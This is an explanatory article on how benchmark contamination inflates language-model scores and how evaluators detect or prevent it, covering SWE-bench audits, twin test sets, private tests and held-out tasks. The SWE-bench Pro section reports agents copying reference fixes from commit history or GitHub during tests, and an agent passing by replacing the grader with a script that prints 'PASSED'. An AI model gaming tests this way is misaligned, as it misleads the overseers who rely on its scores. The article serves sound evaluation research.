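Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers, and they rule out its mathematical ability as the explanation. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in ways besides being new. Random rewards might, for example, strengthen a way of reasoning that helps with competition problems but not with long decimals. New competition problems would have been a better control.

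Even the weaker conclusion undermines the earlier claims. A Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 can't show that a training method improves reasoning, because the model may already have memorised many of the problems. Wu and colleagues recommend testing such methods on uncontaminated problems and on several model families.

### Detection after reinforcement learning

Likelihood scores work badly for finding items that leaked during reinforcement learning, because this training rewards the model's own solutions instead of teaching it to reproduce a given text.

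In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added half the items of several tests to the reinforcement-learning data of open models. They applied existing detectors to the models' answers instead of the questions, and the detectors did little better than chance at identifying which items had been added.

Their own method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model is stuck on one solution. It works in three steps:

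1. The model solves the problem, always choosing the most probable token.
2. The auditor shows the model its solution and asks for a different one.
3. A program calculates the model's uncertainty at each token of both solutions and compares the two sequences.

If the sequences are very similar, the model has probably followed the same path despite the instruction, and the method flags the problem as seen. Tao and colleagues report AUC improvements of up to 30% over earlier methods. But their tests included the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each, so each of those two comparisons used just 15 seen and 15 unseen problems. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

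Other evidence suggests that a negative result is little assurance that a reasoning model's training data was free of leakage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can hide the signal most detectors rely on, while the score remains inflated.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 with help from expert reviewers. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault in it, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) says the company no longer reports scores on it because models had trained on some of the problems and fixes, and because many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions.

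OpenAI used GPT-5 to test other models for leakage. For each problem, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, reference fix and hidden tests, then had 15 turns to elicit information about the problem from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could change its instructions and questions, and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the problem had appeared. A second judge checked the strongest apparent cases of leakage to make sure that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

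All three models produced details of at least some problems or fixes. OpenAI published one example for each, and they are not equally convincing:

- **GPT-5.2** received part of a description from Django, a web framework. The description said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model supplied the line that the reference fix had added, which also covers a missing password. It could have inferred the part about the username from the hint, but not so easily the part about the password.
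- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the file and function involved in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code. But the fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the project beforehand, and the prompt had already mentioned what the fix was meant to stop. The model could have answered from an older copy of Astropy without having seen the fix.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the identifier of another Django problem. It produced details from the description, the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. This is the strongest example because the prompt gave so little away.

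OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and found some leakage there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

In a separate audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of all the problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The other 5.1% had other faults.

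These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model had found difficult. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 it did not cover may contain more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Its earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, also mentioned on the page, looks too low in light of the audit.

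The two findings are connected because a model that has seen the fix has an advantage when a test demands something the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1.

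If the 82 flawed problems were impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 84%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have solved at least 51 of them. That doesn't prove it remembered the fixes, since reviewers described the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a capable model can sometimes guess a conventional function name. But a score in this range partly measures how well a model anticipates unstated requirements, whether by memory or guesswork.

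### From recall to the score

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage without hints, it has almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy. It may have seen the passage somewhere other than the benchmark. For example, GPT-5.2 could have learned its line of code from any later version of Django. Failure to recall an item is only weak evidence that the model never trained on it, since models in the planting experiments could not write out MATH solutions after training on a single copy.

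Evidence that a model can recall test items also doesn't show how much leakage raised its score. In the inflation formula *c* × (*m* − *a*), a completion test gives at best a rough estimate of *c*, the share of leaked items. Suppose the leaked items were exactly the 54.6% of MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete. If the model would have solved 60% of them anyway, the leak could have added between 0 and 22 points. If it would have solved 90%, the leak could have added at most 5.5 points.

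Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, approach the problem from the other side and estimate the inflation without looking for leaked items. They call a model contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its performance on a similar test would predict. A direct comparison of the two scores isn't enough, because one test may be harder. ConStat therefore uses other models to convert between them:

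1. Run about 20 reference models on both tests.
2. Match the scores by rank, so that the tenth-best score on one test corresponds to the tenth-best on the other, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspected model's score on the original benchmark from its score on the similar test.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score, and repeat the calculation with random resamples of the models and questions to see how much of the difference could be chance.

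In one example from the paper, a model scores 60% on the similar test, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting 60 from 72 would give only 12 points, an underestimate because the original benchmark is harder.

The comparison test determines what kind of inflation ConStat can find. A rephrased version of the benchmark shows whether the model depends on the exact wording. Newly generated questions of the same kind show whether it depends on particular items. A different benchmark for the same skill shows whether its ability extends beyond the original benchmark.

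Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on benchmark items or paraphrases. With newly generated questions, it detected 98% of the contaminated models, and its estimates of score inflation closely matched the gap between the models' scores on the half of each benchmark they had trained on and the half they had not. Among released models, it estimated that scores were inflated by 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and for Llama 3 70B on ARC. None of the reference models did significantly worse on rephrased questions, so there was no sign that they depended on exact wording.

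Comparing a model's scores on different benchmarks can be misleading. ConStat estimated that Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 39 points too high on GSM8K, based on its MathQA results. But models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K, while the MathQA test required them to choose an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference, together with Phi-2's training in reasoning, explains the result.

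ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If they have all trained on GSM8K too, a model with a typical amount of inflation looks normal. Testing on newly generated questions can also fail to detect inflation. In the MuSR experiments, training on half of the mysteries raised accuracy on the other half just as much, so testing on new mysteries from the same generator would have found nothing unusual.

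## New, private and dated test sets

Evaluators who can't inspect or clean a model's training data can still change the test. They can write new questions to match the old ones, use only questions that are newer than the model, or keep the questions secret.

### Twin test sets

A twin test set is a new test written to match an older one in content and difficulty. If a model scores lower on the twin, its score on the original may be inflated. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K. Human annotators read three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed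 this check, and 1,375 of those passed a final quality review. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

GSM1k and GSM8K problems looked alike to people. When annotators had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems.

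Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size, while the leading models of 2024 barely dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to drop more, but the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorised items were probably only part of the cause.

A model whose score doesn't drop on new problems may still have trained on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it's more likely that a strong model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones, so a leak adds little to its score.

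Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set stricter conditions for a twin, which they call a retro-holdout. They rewrote part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, until the new version passed four checks:

- Models older than TruthfulQA scored about the same on both versions.
- The new questions were about as similar to one another, measured by embeddings, as the old ones.
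- A classifier trained to tell old questions from new ones was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
- People who saw two old questions and a new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

"Benchmark Inflation: Revealing LLM Performance Gaps Using Retro-Holdouts" (2024) describes a new test set built to closely match the Misconceptions questions in TruthfulQA, a public benchmark. Comparing 20 models on the two sets showed that public benchmark scores were inflated by up to 16 percentage points. The estimated inflation was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

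A twin passed each check if a statistical test found no significant difference, but a test can miss a real difference when the sample is too small. For one of the older models, the difference between the versions was 3.3 points with a margin of error of 8. The new questions could therefore be several points harder and still pass the check. That extra difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points, but it makes the figure for Mistral 7B much less certain.

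### When the new test is harder

Image-recognition researchers had run into this problem earlier. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, remade the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures. They split the drop in a model's score into three parts:

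old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the advantage a model has on the items in the old test, for example because its developers tuned it on them. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of images. Sampling error is chance variation, which is about one point for 10,000 images.

Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Across all the models, the new ImageNet score was roughly

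new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test therefore came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. The later models had slightly smaller drops than the earlier ones, and the ranking barely changed. If researchers had spent years fitting their models to the old images, the later models should have had larger drops. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, scores returned almost exactly to the old level.

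The creators of the new ImageNet test set had tried to make it as difficult as the old one. They asked about ten people whether each image showed the object in its label, and chose new images for which the share saying yes was the same as for the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the flaw in this method. With only ten answers, an unclear image sometimes gets nine yeses by luck. The pool of new candidates contained many more unclear images than ImageNet did, so more of its high scores were due to luck.

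In a simplified model of this process, *n* people rate each image, and *α* and *β* describe the spread of quality in the pool. A share *n* / (*n* + *α* + *β*) of the selected images has the intended quality, and the rest are no better than the unfiltered pool. With *n* = 10 and *α* = *β* = 2, that share is 71%.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 people judge whether each image matched its label. On average, 85.2% said yes for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After the researchers corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

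A language test can have the same problem if its builders use a noisy measure to match it to the original test. GSM1k's builders judged difficulty by the number of calculation steps in each solution, which they called a rough estimate. The small drops among leading models suggest that GSM1k was not much harder than GSM8K overall, so the larger drops for Phi and Mistral are more convincing than they would be alone.

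### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a question written after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and labelled each with its date. Evaluators can score a model using only problems dated after its cutoff, or look for leakage by comparing its scores on problems from before and after.

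DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems that LiveCodeBench took from the contest site LeetCode, but almost none of those from September. LiveCodeBench has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. An error of that size is too small to explain this drop, but it could explain many of the smaller changes between months.

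The affected models' scores most likely dropped because DeepSeek's training data contained LeetCode problems and their solutions. Harder problems could also have lowered the scores, but GPT-4 Turbo and several other models showed no comparable drop over the same months. The affected models' scores also stayed fairly steady on problems from AtCoder, another contest site.

Smaller drops are harder to interpret. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics preprints. They tested eight models and found that accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher for papers published after the cutoff. Leakage can't explain an increase, and the researchers suggest that the newer papers contained easier results. If a change in difficulty can raise accuracy by two points, it could also lower it by two, so a drop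 of that size is not good evidence of leakage.

The wording of the questions also affects whether scores drop after the cutoff. When the researchers blanked out terms in the abstracts of such papers and asked models to fill them in, scores were usually lower for papers published after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. They also had a language model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on the newer problems in their original wording, but showed no clear drop when the problems were reworded.

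Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that a drop in scores on problems published after a model's training cutoff is a fragile sign of contamination. But their result doesn't rule out that the models trained on the older problems. If a model has memorized a problem's wording, rewording the problem will hide the memorization and remove the drop.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. The researchers say that the lack of a drop does not rule out contamination.

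### Tests that keep changing

The questions in a dated test get old, so it needs a steady supply of new ones. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace about a sixth of their 1,000 questions each month. They wait a month before publishing new questions, so about a sixth are private at any time, and a new model could have trained on the rest.

White and colleagues mainly replace the oldest and the easiest tasks, which makes the test harder over time. Suppose a model averages 70% and an update replaces a sixth of the questions. If the model scored 90% on the removed questions and scores 40% on their replacements, its average falls to about 62% although the model hasn't changed. Scores are comparable only within one version of the test, so the organisers have to rerun older models after every update. They planned to limit the leaderboard to about 50 models to keep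 this affordable. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, drew on LiveBench results for 58 models.

Automation makes updates cheaper. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to find recent images and write questions about them. An update costs about $30 and takes one to two hours. In a manual check, 96% of the answers were correct. At that rate, more than 200 of the 5,900 questions would have wrong answers.

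The new version also doesn't measure quite the same abilities as the original. Across six models, the correlation between the two versions was 0.89 for average scores but only 0.52 for scores on individual tasks. Some of the images may also be old. The system limits its keyword searches to images uploaded in the past year, but people sometimes upload old pictures.

### Who holds a private test

A private test can last longer because its questions never appear on the web. But to score a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. The developer then has the questions, though not the official answers. Outsiders have to trust the developer not to use them.

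GSM1k's builders accepted this risk because they believed developers don't usually train on such data. As a precaution, they kept back a few finished problems they never sent to anyone. If a model later does much better on the problems they sent than on the ones they kept back, that would suggest a leak.

Al-Lawati and colleagues describe an alternative in which a trusted third party runs the model and the test together in a secure environment. But companies rarely want to hand over their models' weights, and the cost especially burdens open-source developers.

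Some developers have access to a "private" test. In January 2025, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Readers who compared OpenAI's scores with those of its competitors had to rely on that agreement and on a smaller holdout set.

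Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, describes 1,865 programming tasks, divided into a public set, a held-out set, and a set drawn from startups' private code. Outside engineers later found serious faults in the public tasks, but they can't check the private ones, which may have similar faults.

### Wearing out a hidden test

Developers learn about a hidden test from their scores, even if no question leaks. Suppose someone fills in 101 answer sheets at random for a test of 1,000 true-or-false questions and learns only the score of each sheet. They reverse the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote across the sheets. The combined sheet should score about 60%, although the person knows nothing about the subject. They would still score 50% on new questions.

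Developers do something less extreme when they test many versions of a model and publish the best score. If 27 models each have a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors on a 500-question test are independent, the best will score about 54.5% on average. Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between anonymous answers. Choosing the luckiest of many entries inflates a rank just as overfitting to fixed items would, even though Chatbot Arena's questions change all the time.

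In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" that reveals less about the hidden data. It works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model, and a program scores it on both the training data and the hidden data.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the hidden data.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the hidden score with some random noise added.
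4. The program adds noise to the threshold too, and stops answering after it has reported a certain number of large differences.

With these rules, the holder can accurately answer a huge number of queries, even when they depend on earlier results. In an experiment with random labels, where no method can truly beat 50% accuracy, ordinary reuse of a holdout made a useless classifier look good, while the reusable holdout correctly gave a score of about 50%.

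The method is hard to apply to language-model benchmarks because it needs training data of the same kind as the test, which few of them have. It also can't help if the questions themselves leak.

The remade ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests suggest that reuse alone did little to make the originals less reliable, even after years of tuning. This is less reassuring for small tests, where luck affects scores more.

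### Canary strings, passwords and licences

Some benchmark builders publish their questions but try to keep them out of training data by putting a canary string, a long random code, in every file of the test. Model developers can search for the code and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on at least one such document.

Canary strings work only if developers filter for them and copies of the test include them. Someone who copies a single question to a forum, or translates it, usually leaves the string out. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, had a canary string, but OpenAI's report on GPT-4 says that parts of BIG-bench entered the training data by accident, so OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results.

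A password-protected file keeps out crawlers, but not people who download the test for a legitimate reason. GPQA's creators used both a password and a canary string and asked readers not to post the questions online. The Soofi S team still accidentally mixed paraphrased GPQA questions into its training data.

Licences are another deterrent. SWE-bench Pro's public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. Scale AI hoped this would discourage companies from training on the code, but OpenAI and Anthropic both found signs that some of the fixes had leaked into training data.

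### SWE-bench Pro since February 2026

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

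An independent audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also includes tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least 75 of the broken ones, whether through memorization, good guesses or weak tests.

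Some agents also found answers during the test by copying fixes from a project's commit history, the record of changes stored with its code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports scores from a test environment that its developers had modified to prevent such copying.

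Agents with web access could get the fixes from the projects' public GitHub pages. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked. The other 114 make up about 16% of the benchmark, so web access can inflate a score more than many training leaks do.

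The V2 team, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. For each repaired instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. During a test, agents can now reach only the model, and a program grades their changes in a fresh copy of the project. Previously, an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

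The team changed or removed 66% of the original tasks, though not all of these were necessarily broken. In 223 of them, it changed only the grading files, often to run fewer unrelated tests.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. V2 therefore still separates weaker systems but hardly distinguishes the best ones.

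These scores could also include memorisation, because the fixes were public before the models were trained, and Dan and colleagues say that their protocol prevents only retrieval during the test. One of their results does count against widespread memorisation. In a sample of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that every system they had tested on the old version had failed. In one of these, the hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". A model that had memorised the reference fix would probably have passed anyway. However, these failures are little evidence about whether models had memorised the tasks they passed.

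### Publishing a test without its text

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more radical remedy, publishing tests in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. It relies on how a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text. As the model reads a question, each of its layers calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model then uses these stored numbers to write its answer and no longer needs the question's text.

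A benchmark builder would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model, then publish the model's stored keys and values, another list of numbers for the last token, and the answer in plain text. An evaluator would translate the numbers into another model's format and let that model continue from there.

This would probably prevent most accidental leaks of the questions, because an ordinary pretraining program expects text. But the claim on the Al-Lawati and colleagues poster that fine-tuning "is blocked too" appears to be wrong. If a model can answer from the stored numbers, it can also calculate the probability of each token in the published answer. A developer can then use the usual training loss:

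loss = −Σ ln *p*(answer token | stored numbers, earlier answer tokens)

The developer can lower this loss by adjusting the model's weights while keeping the stored numbers fixed. The model would then learn to give the published answers to the published numbers, which is enough to cheat on the test.

Keeping the text secret is also harder than the paper suggests. It acknowledges that attackers can recover the text from some older model designs, but describes newer ones as much safer. In the first layer of a standard Transformer, a token's value depends only on the token, the model's weights and, in some designs, the token's position. Anyone with the weights can calculate the value for every token in the vocabulary and look up the matches. The newer designs store fewer numbers per token, but still enough to tell most tokens apart.

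The paper suggests adding noise, scrambling the numbers or keeping the anchor model's weights secret. But evaluators need those weights to calculate the translation the paper describes. If a third party keeps the weights and calculates the translation for them, the test again depends on a gatekeeper.

The paper does not test the complete system. It cites research on connecting parts of different models and on moving fine-tuning adjustments between them, but translating a whole question may introduce errors. A low score could then result from either a weak model or a bad translation. The format also suits single questions much better than tests of coding agents, whose later inputs depend on their earlier actions.

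Storage is a smaller problem. For Llama 2 7B, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take up about 50 gigabytes, or 350 megabytes if the builder discards more than 99% of them. According to evidence cited in the paper, discarding them has little effect on performance.

Readers also couldn't check the questions for mistakes. The proposed check, comparing a model's results on the original and encoded versions, would reveal translation errors but not a badly written question. Engineers found the misleading instructions in SWE-bench Pro because they could read them.

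## Holding out whole tasks

A private test with newly written questions can show that a model solves problems it has never seen. Some developers make the stronger claim that their model can do a kind of task it was never trained on. To test this, they have to keep every dataset that teaches the task out of training, so they first have to decide which datasets belong to the same task.

This became a practical problem around 2021, when researchers began fine-tuning models on many datasets rewritten as requests and responses, a method called instruction tuning. They hoped the models would then carry out new kinds of requests zero-shot, meaning without any solved examples in the prompt.

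### FLAN's clusters and T0's held-out tasks

Google tuned FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, on public datasets. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* describes how the team sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data contained nothing from any cluster the dataset belonged to. They therefore tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, using data from the other clusters.

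One cluster was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. When the team tested inference, it also removed the paraphrase cluster, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. To test reading comprehension that depends on common sense, it removed the clusters for ordinary reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. The team acknowledged that assigning datasets to clusters was partly subjective.

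FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets in zero-shot tests, but instruction tuning improved results on only three of seven common-sense and pronoun tasks that resembled ordinary sentence completion. It also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. In the larger models, held-out scores generally rose as the tuning data included more task clusters.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, took a slightly different approach with T0, a model of 11 billion parameters. They held out four task types at once, so a single model could be tested on all of them:

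- natural language inference;
- coreference resolution, or working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to;
- sentence completion;
- word sense disambiguation, or deciding which meaning a word has in context.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although it was about 16 times smaller.

Sanh and colleagues call task categories "fuzzy". They grouped datasets mainly by format because skills are hard to separate. "Common sense" datasets, for example, cover anything from do-it-yourself instructions to American cultural norms. But a dataset grouped under question answering can still contain a held-out task. Every question in ReCoRD, for example, amounts to finding what a phrase refers to. They kept ReCoRD out of the main T0 model's training data, but considered it impractical to check every other dataset for similar questions.

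FLAN left paraphrases out of the training data, but the team kept them for two reasons. First, paraphrase requires each sentence to follow from the other, whereas inference requires only that one follow from the other, and a manual review of two inference datasets found almost no pairs that were also paraphrases. Second, earlier research had found that training on a paraphrase dataset before an inference dataset lowered the inference score.

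Neither reason is conclusive. The review shows that the two tasks often have different correct answers, but a model may still learn to compare sentences from one and use that skill in the other. The model in the earlier research later trained on inference itself, so the result is weak evidence about a model that gets no inference training. T0 did better than FLAN on two inference datasets and worse on another, but the models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the paraphrases.

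### An example with six datasets

Suppose a researcher has these six invented datasets and wants to test zero-shot inference on the last one.

| Dataset | Request | Task type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | Is this film review favourable? | Sentiment |
| Reports | Summarise this report in one sentence. | Summarisation |
| Forum | Do these two questions ask the same thing? | Paraphrase |
| Headlines | Do these two headlines report the same event? | Paraphrase |
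| Leases | Does this statement follow from the lease? | Inference |
| News | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | Inference |

If the researcher held out only News, the model would still learn the same task from Leases. The researcher therefore holds out both, but leaves Forum and Headlines in the training data. The model learns from those two to answer "yes" whenever two texts describe the same event without contradicting each other.

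In one News item, the model must decide whether "The café closed at midday" follows from "The café shut at noon after a pipe burst". The model's rule gives the correct answer, "yes". If the rule gets 42 of 50 "yes" items and 38 of 50 other items right, the model scores 80% on News. The researcher might report this as inference without training, although the model is only comparing sentences as it learned to do with paraphrases.

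Swapping the sentences would reveal use of the rule. "The café shut at noon after a pipe burst" doesn't follow from "The café closed at midday", which doesn't mention a pipe, but the rule still gives "yes". A test with many such pairs in both orders would therefore separate inference from paraphrase detection better than the original 100 items.

The researcher could also remove Forum and Headlines and train again. But if the score fell to 60%, the drop might come from training on fewer kinds of task, which also lowered FLAN's scores. It would be fairer to replace the two paraphrase datasets with two unrelated datasets of the same size.

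### Why these splits lost their force

The held-out tasks for FLAN and T0 were excluded from tuning, but not from pretraining. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with answers, which is exactly the training data for a quiz task. They suspect such pages explain much of the zero-shot ability of pretrained models.

The T0 team searched the model's pretraining corpus for the held-out test items. In ANLI, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if a hypothesis follows from a premise, 337 of 1,000 premises had a match, but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses did. This is good evidence that the model had not memorised the ANLI test. It doesn't show that inference was a new task, because the model could have learned inference from other sentences on the web.

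Current decontamination has the same limit. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find copies, near-duplicates and paraphrases. A training task that requires the same kind of work on a different problem can pass this check.

Developers also had good reason to put held-out tasks back into training. Sanh and colleagues trained T0+ on T0's data plus datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3. For T0++, they also added most of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, leaving only natural language inference and the BIG-bench tasks held out. The additions usually improved BIG-bench results, so someone who wanted a useful model would probably choose T0++, while T0 was better for studying transfer to new tasks. Olmo 3's midtraining data later drew partly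 on Flan, the public collection that grew out of Google's experiment.

Pretraining itself became less independent of the tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists several ways this happened, none of which requires test items to leak into the training data. The developers of Qwen and an early OLMo model added instruction data to pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

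*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes this kind of selection explicit. Its method ranks a sample of web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a small classifier to recognise the top 10%. The classifier scores the whole corpus, and by default the developer keeps the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. The resulting model may be better at the target tasks, but its scores on them can't show how well it would do on tasks nobody had in mind when selecting the data.

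### An early test of task contamination

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, tried to measure how much earlier exposure to a task had helped supposedly zero-shot and few-shot models (few-shot means the prompt includes a few solved examples). They consider a task contaminated if the model's pretraining data contains training examples for it, even if it contains none of the test items.

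One study tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets. For each model and dataset, it checked whether the dataset came out before or after the model's training data was collected. Models beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, significantly more often on datasets that came out before their training data was collected.

In 51 of the 56 pairs with a newer dataset, the model also showed no sign that it could write examples of the task on request. The model did significantly better than the majority baseline in only one of those 51. Li and Flanigan conclude that models rarely succeed at classification tasks when task contamination is impossible.

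That conclusion is too strong, even for the models of the time. A capable model can make up an example of a task it understands, so excluding models that do this may remove the most capable ones rather than the contaminated ones. To control for difficulty, the researchers left out tasks known to be hard for language models, and they found that a conventionally fine-tuned model did no worse on the newer datasets. But a task that is easy for a fine-tuned model can still be hard for a model given only a short description.

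A direct search for task examples in two small tuning sets gave mixed evidence. Vicuna's tuning data contained 33 examples of RTE, an inference dataset, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on that task than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But Alpaca, another LLaMA-based model, had its largest gain, 24.2 points, on a dataset for which the search found no examples. All 12 models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so it is now mainly useful as history.

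### Unseen evaluation suites

Developers can rarely keep a whole task out of training, so some set aside certain benchmarks and don't use them to make development decisions. The Allen Institute for AI did this for Tülu 3, a family of post-trained models it released in 2024. It used a development suite to choose data and training settings, and ran a separate unseen suite only after making those choices. The development suite included MATH, HumanEval and MMLU. To test the same skills, the unseen suite included a DeepMind mathematics test, a harder programming test called BigCodeBench, and MMLU-Pro.

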